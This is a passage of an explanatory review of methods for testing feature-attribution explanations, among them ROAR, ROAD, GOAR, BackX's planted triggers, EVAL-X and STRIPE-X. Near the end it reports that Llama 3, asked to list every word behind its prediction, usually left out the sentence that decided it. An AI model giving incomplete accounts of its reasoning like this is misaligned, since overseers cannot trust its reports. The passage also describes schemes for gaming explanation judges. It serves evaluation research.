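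Their results call for caution because the test fills the deleted features with the baseline that integrated gradients uses to represent missing features, which gives that method an advantage. Leakage could also account for part of the success, since label information in the masks raises the score when a test keeps the highest-ranked features. Freezing the earlier layers prevents the network from developing new detectors for mask shapes, but the last layer can still use existing ones, such as those that respond to a sunglasses-shaped hole.

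Still, the test does not always favour integrated gradients. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method did no better than random deletion.

Cai and colleagues defend the shared baseline and criticise ROAD for departing from it. Integrated gradients explains how the prediction changes between a baseline, such as a black image, and the real image. If the test fills deleted pixels with something other than black, it measures a different change from the one the method explained. The objection is reasonable, but when the baseline is conspicuous, matching it means using a fill that a retrained network can easily detect, so the test cannot also hide the mask.

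### Smooth masks still have an advantage

ROAR's bias toward smooth explanations remains even with a better fill or a classifier that isn't retrained. Blurring the attribution maps had improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81, and a filter that replaces each attribution value with the highest one nearby improved it in 76.

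They also measured the total variation of the masks, which is low when neighbouring pixels mostly have the same value and high when the mask is grainy. In ROAR without blurring, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. This correlation alone is weak evidence of a bias, since better methods might also happen to produce smoother maps. The blurring experiment is more convincing because it changes only the maps. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, was the exception and did not clearly benefit from blurring.

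In their two-pixel example, the label is the colour of the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. The attribution method gives the first pixel a score of 2 and the second a score of 1 for model A, and the reverse for model B. The test deletes the pixel with the higher score. A processing step then replaces the first score with the sum of the two, and the second with slightly less than that sum.

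| Map | Scores | Pixel deleted | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original | 2 and 1 | First | 50% |
| Model B, original | 1 and 2 | Second | 100% |
| Either model, processed | 3 and 2.9 | First | 50% |

The processed map explains neither model, yet the average accuracy after deletion falls from 75% to 50%, a better ROAR score.

The processing step was chosen to favour the pixel that determines the label. A step that favoured the other pixel would have raised accuracy to 100%. The example therefore shows only that the score and the information can move in opposite directions, and the experiments with real images are needed to show that a simple blur usually improves the score.

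Blurring may make an explanation better in practice. Raw gradients are noisy, and averaging nearby scores might identify the important regions more reliably. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because processing can make information easier to use without adding any, as decryption does. Some of the 76 improvements may be of this sort. But smooth masks do better even when they explain nothing, as the random rectangles on bird photographs did.

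The advantage arises because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. With a correlation of 0.89, a single direct neighbour accounts for 79% of the variation in a pixel, so deleting isolated pixels removes little information, while deleting a block also removes the neighbours. ROAD's fill probably makes this difference larger for a fixed classifier. It nearly restores a photograph with scattered gaps, and was exact in the example with 80 and 100, but it can only spread the surrounding colours across a large hole.

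This bias is therefore separate from class information leakage. In the leakage identity, it affects the feature information, while leakage comes from the mask information and the mitigator, so hiding the masks completely would not remove the bias.

A test that required every method to delete one rectangle of a fixed size would remove the advantage of smooth masks. But if the rectangle covered the object, its position could still reveal whether the object had been on the left or the right.

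Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the masks alongside the ROAR or ROAD score. If two methods produce equally smooth masks, smoothness is unlikely to explain a difference between their scores. If the method with smoother masks scores better, the comparison is only weak evidence that it explains the classifier better.

### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all, because deletion is all or nothing. A test that deletes pixels cannot distinguish two explanations that select the same pixels but weight them differently. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. An explanation that scores these pixels 1 and 2 matches the differences, unlike one that scores them 2 and 1. But if either pixel is enough to tell the classes apart, accuracy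 falls only after both are deleted, so the two explanations get the same result.

GOAR instead subtracts the attribution map from the image, in steps of increasing strength. This leaves a new edit trace, because the subtracted map often contains patterns that never occur in natural images. To remove them, GOAR adds noise to each edited image and cleans it with a diffusion model trained on ordinary examples. It retrains the classifier at every strength and counts how many examples the classifier has got wrong at least once.

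Without the cleaning step, every attribution method did worse than a random map, and the retrained networks responded to grid-like patterns that the original network had not used. Park and colleagues attribute this to class information leakage. The result suggests that an edit can give a retrained classifier a cue even when it deletes no pixels.

To check that GOAR gives better scores to more accurate explanations, the team used artificial data with 64 features and added increasing amounts of noise to a correct explanation. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise increased, while those of ROAR and ROAD did not change. On tabular datasets where a simple model provided the correct explanation, GOAR's ranking usually matched it more closely than ROAR's did. On an income dataset, the correlation with one measure of correctness was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR.

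The method assumes that the diffusion model removes the marks of the edit without restoring what the edit took away. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss broad, gradual patterns, and Cai and colleagues object that a generator makes it impossible to control exactly what changes. Some of the apparent loss is also due to chance, because an example that a retrained network misclassifies by chance at one strength stays in the error count permanently. The team corrects for part of this by comparing each method with a random map.

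GOAR and ROAR also measure somewhat different things. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable for ranking individual pixels by importance.

### Planting a cue whose importance is known

The other approaches infer the quality of an explanation from a drop in accuracy. BackX, a backdoor-based benchmark by Yang and colleagues, instead creates a classifier for which part of the correct explanation is known. The team adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. A classifier trained on this data assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. The trigger is a deliberate shortcut, and a good explanation of such a prediction should highlight it.

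To test an attribution method, they take an image with the trigger and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean version of the image. If the method has found the trigger, this removes it, and the classifier should predict the original class again. They measure how often the trigger still works, how much of it the method found, and how far the classifier's confidence in the two classes returns to its original level.

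The classifier stays the same throughout, so it cannot learn from the masks. The replacement pixels come from a real photograph of the same scene, so there is no blank area or generated content. An image with half a trigger may still be an unusual input for the classifier, and Yang and colleagues concede that they cannot fully eliminate this problem. They can avoid it by comparing the highest-ranked pixels with the trigger's known position, which requires no edited image.

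That comparison assumes that the classifier uses the whole trigger. A high success rate shows that the trigger is enough to change the prediction, but the classifier might respond to only one corner of it. A correct explanation would then highlight only that corner and get a lower score for missing the rest.

BackX also assumes that a method which finds a planted trigger will be equally good at explaining ordinary predictions. A trigger is a single cue with a known location and an overwhelming effect, whereas the evidence for a bird species may be spread over the beak, the feathers and the background. A method could find the trigger every time and still fail to divide the credit correctly among several cues.

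## Explainers trained to select features, and judges trained on random masks

The explanations tested so far came from methods applied to an already trained classifier. Many of these methods are slow because they run the classifier many times for each example. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, are faster because they use a selector that picks the features in a single step. Both train the selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected features, and both limit or penalise the number of features selected.

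This arrangement does not require the selected features to be informative, which is how L2X encoded the identity of a handwritten digit in its choice of a single pixel.

### How a selector can signal the label

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the label is "same" or "different". Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict the label, so a faithful explanation has to show both. But a selector could show the first coin whenever the two match and the second whenever they differ. The predictor would then get every label right by checking which coin is visible, regardless of how it landed.

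The penalty on features favours the code, because the penalty for showing both coins is twice the penalty for showing one. It would be lower still if the explainer showed the first coin for "same" and nothing for "different".

Jethani and colleagues proved their single-feature result by counting masks. With D features, D masks show exactly one, so the selector can assign a different feature to each of up to D classes. To encode class probabilities too, it needs a different mask for each set of probabilities. An MNIST image allows 785 masks with at most one visible pixel and 307,721 with at most two, so the selector would rarely run out of masks.

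Like L2X, VIBI trains a selector and a predictor together, and it has the same problem. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) reports that VIBI reached 72% accuracy from one pixel in an irrelevant part of the image.

A selector can also show relevant features but omit the feature that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative further evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show only the scan or only the X-ray, and the predictor could infer the troponin result from which one it received. A doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin had mattered.

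Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control-flow feature because it determines which other features matter. They prove that when each branch uses a different set of features, joint training favours leaving control-flow features out, because the mask already shows which branch applies.

### Training the predictor on random masks

To prevent the predictor from learning the selector's code, their explanation method, REAL-X, trains it on examples in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input or label. The selector learns to choose features from which this predictor does well, but the predictor never trains on the selector's masks. EVAL-X trains a separate predictor in the same way and uses it as a judge to score the selections made by any method.

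Random masks work because they are unrelated to the label, so the mask information in the leakage identity is zero. The judge can learn only from the visible values. In the two-coin example, it would learn that either coin alone leaves a 50% chance of "same". The selector would then gain nothing from the code and would have to show both coins to do better than guessing.

The team built BASE-X to isolate the effect of the random masks. It uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the two networks together. The table gives the results on MNIST, where a network given the whole images scored 97.8%.

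| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

BASE-X did about as well as REAL-X when scored by its own predictor but 30 points worse under EVAL-X, probably because of the joint training. BASE-X showed few pixels or none for some images of 1 and 7, which suggests that it was using near-empty masks as a code.

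The team found the same pattern in 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The predictors of L2X and BASE-X were right about 75.0% and 74.3% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0% and 51.7% of the time on the same selections, little better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X selected medically relevant areas, though a network could have used those areas differently from a radiologist.

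On three artificial datasets with a control-flow feature, REAL-X always selected that feature. The other methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

### Masks the judge has rarely seen

A perfectly trained judge would give the correct probability of each label for any set of visible features, but a real one has to estimate these probabilities from limited examples. The artificial datasets had 11 features and therefore only 2,048 possible masks, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate network for each mask as a check. EVAL-X's AUCs were at most 0.027 lower than those of the separate networks. Both ranked the methods in nearly the same order, although L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset.

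An MNIST image has about 10²³⁶ possible masks, but almost every training mask shows between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels, and a mask with one visible pixel practically never occurs. L2X's 11.4% is about the score an irrelevant pixel should get, but EVAL-X produced it on a kind of input it had not trained on. Qin and colleagues also object that a judge like EVAL-X is hard to train well when there are many features.

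REAL-X's results also suggest some error in the judges. On the same selections, its predictor scored 93.8% and EVAL-X scored 86.7%, although both were trained on random masks. The selector had learned to get high accuracy from REAL-X's predictor, and it probably exploited some of that predictor's mistakes.

Training the judge on masks with widely varying numbers of visible features would expose it to more small selections. Most masks would still be absent from training, so the judge would have to generalise from similar ones.

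### A judge that is not the explained model

Qin and colleagues also object that REAL-X identifies features that matter to its own predictor, which may differ from the classifier a user wants to understand. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes a partial solution, which is to train the judge on the true labels when explaining the data and on labels drawn from a model's predictions when explaining that model.

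This makes the judge's task depend on the model, but the judge can still use cues that the model ignores. The deep network tested on the horse photographs hardly reacted to the source tags. A judge trained to reproduce its predictions could still learn that photographs with a tag usually get the label "horse". It would then give a good score to an explanation that highlighted only the tag. Random masks do not prevent the judge from using the tag as a substitute cue.

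Qin and colleagues' own method keeps the original classifier. A generator uses the selected features to reconstruct a complete image, which the classifier labels. A second generator does the same with the remaining features. The selector gets a better score when the classifier repeats its original prediction on the first reconstruction but not on the second.

Because the generators train together with the selector, one of them could in principle learn to read a code in the mask and draw the matching digit. To make the mask harder to recognise, the method fills the gaps with values from other training images before reconstruction. Qin and colleagues note that ROAD's fill would not suit this method, because the few selected pixels give it too little to interpolate from.

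Park and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to both ROAR and EVAL-X. Hiding features one by one makes the result depend on how the data are divided into features. If two images differ in ten pixels, a test may have to delete all ten to make them indistinguishable. In another coordinate system, the same difference could lie along a single coordinate, and one deletion would be enough.

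### Fine-tuning the explained classifier

The test in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the explained model by using a copy of it as the judge. It fine-tunes this copy on examples with random features removed, up to a fraction β of the input, and then uses the same copy to judge every explanation method. Cai and colleagues instead fine-tune on masks derived from the explanation, so they have to repeat the training for each method, and some class information may leak.

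The test then removes a random share α of the s features that the explanation ranks highest and measures the loss of accuracy. It also does this for the remaining features. A good explanation should produce a large loss in the first case and a small one in the second. A selector that signals the class through irrelevant pixels should do badly, because removing those pixels would hardly affect the classifier.

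To keep the edited examples similar to those used in fine-tuning, F-Fidelity limits how much it removes. For an input with N features, the share taken from the highest-ranked ones is

α⁺ = min(α, βN / s).

Suppose an image has 1,000 features, the explanation selects 400, α is 50% and β is 10%. Without the limit, the test would remove 200 of the selected features. The limit allows only 100, so α⁺ falls to 25%. The test would also remove 100 of the 600 unselected features instead of 300.

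The limit controls how many features are missing, but not where they are. In fine-tuning, 100 gaps would be scattered over the whole image, whereas in the test they might all lie on a dog's face. Fine-tuning rarely includes such concentrated gaps, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs is reduced but not eliminated. Removing a random share of the region at least makes its outline less distinct.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded existing explanation methods step by step with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They compared this ranking with the one each test produced, at individual explanation sizes and across all sizes. They report that F-Fidelity recovered the correct ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. Without F-Fidelity's correction, completely random explanations sometimes got better deletion scores than explanations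 that matched the known answer.

Because the correct ranking is known, this is stronger evidence than agreement between two tests, which could share a fault. But random changes probably also make an explanation grainier, so a preference for smooth masks could explain some of the success. The experiment also compares good and bad versions of the same method, which may be easier than comparing two different methods of similar quality.

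F-Fidelity can also help estimate how many features an explanation should contain. Zheng and colleagues show that a faithful explanation's score stays constant over certain ranges of the assumed number of features, and that the lengths of these ranges depend on the true number. This helps because the results of deletion tests can change with the number of features removed, and researchers usually have no independent way to choose that number.

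### A formal definition of encoding

Accuracy under a judge can reveal a crude code like L2X's, but it does not define what separates a code from a legitimate selection. Puli and colleagues provide a definition. Let v be the set of features shown, x_v their values and y the label. Let E_v be 1 if the selector shows exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

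y and E_v are dependent, given x_v.

An explanation is encoding if the selector's choice of features gives information about the label that their values do not. If an explanation is non-encoding, a reader who knows the values learns nothing more about the label from the selector's choice. For example, an explanation that always shows the same features is non-encoding because the choice never varies.

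Puli and colleagues test the definition on an example with three fair coins. The label matches the first coin 90% of the time when the third coin is heads, and the second coin 90% of the time when the third is tails. The third coin plays the same role as troponin.

Suppose the selector shows whichever of the first two coins is relevant and hides the third. If it shows the first coin and that coin is heads, the coin's value alone gives a 70% chance that the label is heads. But the selector's choice of the first coin reveals that the third coin is also heads, which raises the chance to 90%. The explanation is encoding, even though the coin it shows is relevant.

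The definition covers two other kinds of code. A selector could signal pneumonia by showing a patient's height and a common cold by showing hair colour, so that the position of the visible feature encodes the diagnosis. It could also show a misleading word whose usual meaning matches the prediction. If a review says that the reviewer's day was "terrible" and the film was "not great", the selector might detect the negative verdict from "not great" but show only "terrible", which matches the verdict but describes the day.

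### Which scores penalise encoding

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if it never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation, and a strong detector if it scores every non-encoding explanation better than any encoding one.

ROAR meets neither standard. In the three-coin example, deleting the relevant coin leaves no information about the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the explanation gets a perfect score even though it hides the third coin. This failure does not come from a retrained network using the mask as a cue, since Puli and colleagues show that FRESH, which they describe as removing the selected features without leaving a mask, fails in the same way.

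They prove that a perfectly trained EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. They therefore add a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average I(E_v; y | x_v).

EVAL-X is measured here by the average logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better. The penalty is the information that the selection adds to the visible values, and α now sets the size of that penalty. Puli and colleagues used α = 20. For the three coins, the scores work out as follows:

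| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | Best accuracy after ROAR's deletion (lower is better) | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant one of the first two coins | Yes | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| The relevant coin and the third | No | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always the first coin | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the third coin | No | 70% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X correctly ranks the complete explanation first, but it ranks the encoding explanation above both constant explanations. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last. Whether it should be last depends on the purpose. The third coin alone gives no information about the label, while the relevant coin is at least part of the correct explanation.

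STRIPE-X is therefore more useful for detecting encoding than for ranking explanations in general. A non-encoding explanation cannot score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. A score below that bound indicates encoding, provided that the networks used to estimate the score are accurate. The large penalty magnifies small errors in those estimates. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, the correct explanation should have had no penalty, but its score fell from −0.34 to −0.38.

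Each picture in that experiment had four patches, and the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. ROAR gave its best score, 0.69, to the correct explanation and to two encoding explanations. EVAL-X scored both encoding explanations at −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave an explanation that always showed the same animal. STRIPE-X scored the two encoding explanations at −1.30 and −0.87, below the threshold.

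Puli and colleagues also ran REAL-X on these pictures and allowed it to select one patch. It always chose the relevant animal and hid the colour, so it produced an encoding even though it was designed to prevent this. Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature, but in their experiment it could select several features. In Puli and colleagues' pictures, no single patch could show both the colour and the animal, so the one-patch limit is probably why the results differ.

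### Selecting passages of text

In text classification, the selected words are called a rationale, and a selector trained jointly with the predictor can use even punctuation as a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a selector that shows a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one, so the predictor can recover each prediction from one character.

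Suppose every review contains both punctuation marks. Neither mark's presence predicts the label in the original data, but after selection their presence identifies it perfectly. Selection creates the cue, so a search for shortcuts in the original reviews would not find it.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that joint training can create such a false association by accident, even in a clean dataset. For example, the selector might choose full stops slightly more often in positive reviews. If the predictor learned this association, training would push the selector to strengthen it. Liu and colleagues use adversarial attacks to find such associations and then train the predictor not to rely on them. Their method outperformed recent rationale methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets, which suggests that the false associations had been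 hurting performance.

A judge trained on random masks would reject the punctuation code, but Hsia and colleagues found other ways to get a good score from EVAL-X. They first let an ordinary classifier label a film review. Then they selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had reached its decision. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. From the selected words, EVAL-X was right as follows:

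| Words or word fragments shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

This is not entirely a flaw in EVAL-X, because a word such as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review. Its score correctly reflects what the words usually mean, but it does not show whether the classifier used them or whether the selector left out evidence for the opposite verdict.

Their second scheme exploits errors in the judge more directly. They trained four copies of EVAL-X and searched each review for a word that made the copies predict the desired label. A single word or fragment was enough for 84.0% accuracy under the real EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues' proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector does not rule this out, because the proof assumes a judge without such errors.

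Hsia and colleagues also showed how recognisable edited text can be. They trained a network to classify an input as a complete film review, the words selected by an explanation method, or the words left over, and to identify the predicted label in the last two cases. It was right 85.0% to 93.7% of the time, depending on the explanation method. They then used the network to change a classifier's confidence only on edited reviews. For one method, this raised a standard deletion score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations of complete reviews.

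Language models that write their own explanations can also leave out a control-flow feature. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 artificial film reviews with one adjective describing the reviewer's day and another describing the film. A final sentence either confirmed the order or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to predict the sentiment and select every word it had based its prediction on.

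In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. For its five most common selections, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69. The experiment shows that a model asked for a complete explanation may not give one, but because all the reviews followed two templates, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary text.
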